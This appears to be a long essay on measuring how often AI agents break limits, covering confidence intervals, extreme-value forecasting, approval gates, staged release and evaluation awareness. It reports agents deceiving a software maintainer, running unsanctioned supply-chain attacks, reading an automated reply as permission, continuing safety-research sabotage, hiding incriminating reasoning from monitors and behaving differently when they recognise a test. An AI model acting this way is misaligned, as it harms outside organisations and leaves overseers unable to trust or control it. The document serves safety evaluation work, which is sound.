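A clean result is also weaker evidence if the evaluator could have missed violations. If the check catches only half of violations, 122 apparently clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 4.9%. Anthropic faced this problem when it searched its records for cases where its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

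Catching four incidents out of four is compatible with a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents, since that scan would still catch all four about 5% of the time. All four came from tests by the same outside partner, so incidents of another kind might be harder to find. Dividing four by 9.2 million would not give a violation rate, because the first scan had selected those transcripts. Pan and colleagues point out that a count of incidents can't be converted to a rate unless someone has recorded the exposure, such as the number of hours or tool calls.

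### The Princeton safety scores

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety with two scores. A language model checks each task for breaches of a list of limits, such as exposing personal data or deleting records. Compliance is the share of tasks with no breach. The severity score looks only at the tasks with a breach. It gives the worst breach in each task a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), and subtracts the average weight from 1. The combined score is

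safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − severity score)

Two made-up agents with 1,000 tasks each show how the scores behave:

| | Low | Medium | High | Compliance | Severity score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.65 | 0.9965 |
| Agent E, minor breaches fixed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |
| Agent F | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.986 | 0.75 | 0.9965 |

Fixing agent E's minor breaches lowers its severity score from 0.65 to 0.25, although the agent has only improved, so the severity score can be interpreted only alongside compliance. The combined score counts four low-severity breaches as equal to one high-severity breach, so agents E and F tie even though only agent E did something seriously harmful. Few operators would consider deleting a customer database only as bad as leaving four phone numbers unmasked. The number of breaches in each severity class is more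 informative than any of the three scores.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare violations. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, agent E's ten violations would lower the total by less than 0.001, and a slight improvement in how predictable its costs are could offset that drop.

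### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to break into a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack skills. AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for 122 runs in all. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm.

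Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs had been alike and independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI's figures for the individual models show that they weren't alike:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
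| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall rate depends mostly on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as many times, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even with every model behaving the same way.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and still took unsanctioned action, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

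The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore contain far fewer than nine separate decisions to break the limit, and the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

Such dependence also matters in deployment, where many copies of an agent may share an environment. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so one can't simply multiply their failure rates. Suppose a refund agent makes an unauthorised payment in 1% of runs, and a second copy of the model reviews every payment. If the reviewer independently missed 1% of the unauthorised payments, one would get through in every 10,000 runs. If it shared the first copy's blind spots and missed half of the unauthorised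 payments, one would get through in every 200 runs.

The 8.2% figure does not measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. These conditions do not weaken the finding that the agents engaged in such conduct without being told to deceive people.

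### One model, several violation rates

In September, AISI followed up with simulations that drew on earlier incidents and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber classifiers were off again, but the tests touched no live systems. Astra still completed an attack occasionally when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope.

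If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that would produce both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even then, the intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI's own test put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software-security company, quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. AISI had also measured cheating in its ordinary cyber evaluations, where cheating meant any prohibited or out-of-scope action in pursuit of the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model cheated in some runs. For Sol alone, there are now four figures:

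| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | attempted cheating | 12.6% |
| AISI's 122-run evaluation | unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% |
| AISI's simulations | completed attack on an out-of-scope supplier | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's test | going beyond the authorised target | 48% |

A violation rate therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the test. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is compatible with AISI's result, because Astra may respect limits more often than Sol in ordinary work but break them more often when a hard task has no easy permitted solution. To estimate how often an agent will overstep, an operator has to test it in situations like its future work, including difficult ones.

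### Forecasting from the worst test cases

A test of 1,000 situations may produce no violations even though a deployment with a million situations would produce many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict violations in deployment from the smaller test. They estimate each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones found grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

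The method gives each query a score of −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with the probability *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score increases. The method fits that line using the highest scores in the test, then extends it to higher scores.

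Suppose that among 1,000 test situations, the tenth most dangerous has a probability of one in a million and the most dangerous has one in 10,000. The value of −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2 between them, which is a division by 1.5, while situations that dangerous become ten times rarer. If the line continues, every further factor of ten divides −ln *p* by 1.5 again:

| Number of situations | −ln *p* for the most dangerous | Its probability of a violation |
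|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

An evaluator who ran each test situation once would almost certainly see no violations, yet the most dangerous of a million situations would lead to one about once in 15 runs (roughly 7%). This forecast is sensitive to the slope. The rate would be 3.5% if the true divisor were 1.4 and 10.6% if it were 1.6.

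Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that the deployed model is unchanged, that the fitted trend continues, and that the test queries come from the same population as the later ones. The last assumption is the most doubtful for agents. AISI judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier model generations, and says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. A trend fitted to the older tests would not have accounted for the new behaviour.

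Agents also make the probabilities harder to measure. For a fixed piece of text, a model's token probabilities give the chance of producing it. A violation by an agent can take many forms and depends on what the tools return, so the evaluator has to estimate its probability by repeating the run. With 100 repeats, the lowest nonzero rate the evaluator can observe is 1%, which is far too coarse for the example above.

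One way around this is to divide a rare event into stages. AISI gave models a record in which an attempt to sabotage safety research had already begun, and measured how often they carried on. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any of them. If a model began such an attempt in one run out of 10,000 and continued 7% of the time, the rate of sustained sabotage would be seven in a million, too low to measure with any practical number of complete runs. But how often models begin such attempts is still unknown, and a model may respond differently to a history someone else wrote than to its own.

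A developer can check an extreme-value forecast by fitting it to one set of test runs and comparing it with a much larger set of runs from monitored use. If the larger set contains far more violations than forecast, the test runs probably left out an important kind of situation.

### Whether ordinary variance predicts violations

An agent's variability on harmless tasks may not reveal how likely it is to break a limit, so operators may not be able to rely on it to reduce testing. An agent that takes many different routes through a task may eventually take one that breaks a limit, but a consistent agent's usual route may also include an unauthorised shortcut. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke limits quite consistently on the tasks where it broke them at all.

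There is little direct evidence on whether outcome consistency predicts safety violations, and what exists doesn't support a link. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved one of AISI's cyber ranges in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both models therefore had an outcome consistency of 1 on that range. Their rates of unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations were 29.2% and 6.3% respectively, a difference that consistency on the range could not have predicted. This compares only two models on one unusual task, so it can't rule out a link elsewhere.

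Task failure is also a poor proxy for unsafe behaviour. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) placed malicious content in office tasks and tested 20 combinations of model and scaffold on 328 cases. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, and 4,344 of those also completed the task. An alarm triggered only by task failure would have missed about 97% of the unsafe runs. Because the cases contained deliberate attacks, these numbers don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Each combination also ran each case only once, so we can't tell from the data whether unsafe runs were more common where behaviour varied.

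A proper test would measure each agent's run-to-run variance on ordinary tasks and its violations in separate, tempting situations. Comparing agents would require many of them, because with 15, as in the Princeton sample, only a correlation above about 0.51 would be distinguishable from zero. Comparing one agent across situations might be more productive, but at a violation rate of 1%, collecting 50 violations would take about 5,000 runs.

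### Deciding in advance

An evaluator who has already seen the results can find a reason not to count a violation. A threshold protects against this only if the developer sets it before the test, along with the definition of a violation, the number of runs and the consequence of each result. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, a developer can plan 299 runs and allow no violations, or plan 473 and allow one.

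Switching between these plans during the test weakens the guarantee. Suppose the developer starts with 299 runs, sees one violation, and then continues to 473, hoping to see no more. An agent with a true violation rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The developer can correct for this by planning the second stage from the start and requiring more runs.

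The threshold also has to reflect the scale of deployment. If an airline expects 100,000 refund runs a year and will accept only one unauthorised payment, the violation rate must be no higher than 0.001%. Showing this would take about 300,000 test runs without a violation. Few companies could repeat those tests after every change to the model, instructions or tools, and an operator that can't has to limit the harm a violation can cause.

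### Checks before irreversible actions

Pan and colleagues recommend writing down an agent's duties as carefully as a junior employee's and restricting its authority as tightly as an untrusted service account's. A person should have to confirm certain actions, and separate software should enforce the limits so that the agent can't waive them.

Such a gate is much easier to test than an agent's good conduct, because the evaluator can send forbidden payments to it directly instead of waiting for the agent to attempt one. Suppose 299 agent runs contain no attempt at an unauthorised payment, and the gate blocks all 299 test payments. The first result supports an attempt rate below 1% and the second a gate failure rate below 1%, so unauthorised payments should get through in fewer than 0.01% of runs. If each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, the combined bound has at least 90%. Reaching the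 same conclusion from complete runs alone would take about 23,000 runs. The calculation fails if real attempts differ from the test payments, or if the agent searches for a gap in the gate.

A request for approval is useful only if the agent waits for a real answer before acting. In AISI's September simulations, Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older OpenAI models never asked. An evaluator who scored agents by how often they requested permission would have ranked Astra as the most careful of the three.

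In the earlier incident, a person stopped the worst outcome by refusing the code. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run.

### Staged release

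When a developer releases an agent in stages, each stage provides runs that a test could not. Suppose an agent breaks a limit in one run out of 1,000. A short review with 500 runs has a 39% chance of including at least one violation, while a restricted release with 5,000 runs has a 99.3% chance.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports this approach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored use. Long runs with network access were hard to test in a day.

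The restrictions in an early stage also limit what the operator can learn. If the refund agent can only recommend payments, it has no opportunity to make one without permission. Letting it issue refunds of up to $50 creates that opportunity at a tolerable cost, but doesn't show how it will behave with an $800 claim. Each increase in authority therefore needs its own monitoring period and its own threshold for restoring the earlier restrictions.

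### Two decisions at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents escaped from an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company then introduced strict controls on training and evaluation, and later decided that Astra might reach the level of cyber ability it calls Critical. From then on, Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use and go through a restricted period before wider availability as a coding agent. Monitoring covered every run that used tools and could alert people to stop one. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet these requirements until it did.

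In the card, OpenAI attributes this pause to one serious incident and a judgement about capability. It cites no violation rate or number of repeated runs for the decision. A company doesn't need a precise rate to stop after an incident of this kind, but restarting is harder to justify without repeated tests. OpenAI's condition for restarting was that the safeguards were in place, which can be checked but doesn't show how often the agents would still try to break out. The company also added a note to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

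The second decision was about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the worry that existing safeguards may not be enough for future models.

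These accounts suggest that OpenAI had measured conduct as well as capability, which makes this the more relevant precedent. "Not reliably" also implies more than one run. But neither account gives the number of runs, the rate of violations or the threshold that the model missed. An outsider can't tell whether the model overstepped in a third of runs or one in a thousand, so they can't judge whether a later version has improved enough. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the cyber range that Sol failed. According to Help Net Security, Astra succeeded in every completed run. That result concerns ability, and greater ability makes a rare unsanctioned attack more dangerous because it is more likely to work.

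### When training for consistency backfires

A developer who wants consistency might reward an agent for behaving the same way in every run. This training could make violations rarer or more common, because an agent can become consistent by always respecting a limit or by always breaking it.

Suppose an agent breaks a limit 10% of the time in each of seven situations and 60% of the time in each of three others, for an average of 25%. If training makes it always do what it already does most often in each situation, it will never break the limit in the seven and always break it in the three. It is then perfectly consistent, but its violation rate has risen to 30%. An agent with a 1% rate in every situation would instead stop breaking the limit. The effect of the training therefore depends on whether the agent breaks the limit more or less than half the time in each situation, which can't be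 determined from the average alone.

A single run in each of the three bad situations is enough to expose consistent violations, provided the test includes those situations. After deployment, though, disagreement between runs no longer gives any warning of them. Rewarding compliance directly is better than rewarding agreement between runs, but any score used as a target can encourage shortcuts. A refund agent that refuses every claim complies perfectly but fails at its task, so compliance should be reported alongside task success.

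Training can also reduce the number of violations a monitor flags without reducing the number the model commits. OpenAI reports that Astra puts less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol did and controls that reasoning better. Most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it concludes that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol overall. If the number of flags falls by half, the model may be committing half as many violations, or it may be committing just as many while the monitor catches half as many as before. Human review of a random sample of unflagged runs would help to distinguish these explanations.

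Test cases that resemble training examples pose a related problem. For some of its attack tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. Comparing the two halves shows how much of an improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

### When a model recognises a test

More runs don't help if the agent behaves differently because it knows that it is in a test. AISI calls this evaluation awareness. Write *a* for the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r*₁ for its violation rate in those runs and *r*₂ for its rate in the rest. Then

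observed rate = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂

Suppose the model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. If it breaks the limit in 1% of all runs, it does so in 5% of the runs it takes to be real. Similarly, only about 60 of 299 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in deployment, so the upper bound is about 5% rather than 1%.

Recognising a simulation can also raise the violation rate, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may do things that it wouldn't do to real people. AISI says that simulation awareness is the main limitation of its September results, and that it can't yet be certain how far the agents in the July incident believed they were in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. That belief might explain some of what Claude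 did, but real organisations were still affected, and a deployed agent could make the same mistake.

Measuring *a* is difficult. OpenAI counts cases in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or monitor it, which misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models tend to distinguish tests from deployment and whether they can when asked. AISI has also built software that imitates real deployments more closely.

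An evaluator can estimate how much the signs of a test affect an agent's behaviour by running the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the violation rates differ by more than the noise floor, the agent is responding to those signs. If they don't, the agent may have recognised both versions as tests or neither, and the evaluator can find out which only by monitoring the agent in use with limited authority.
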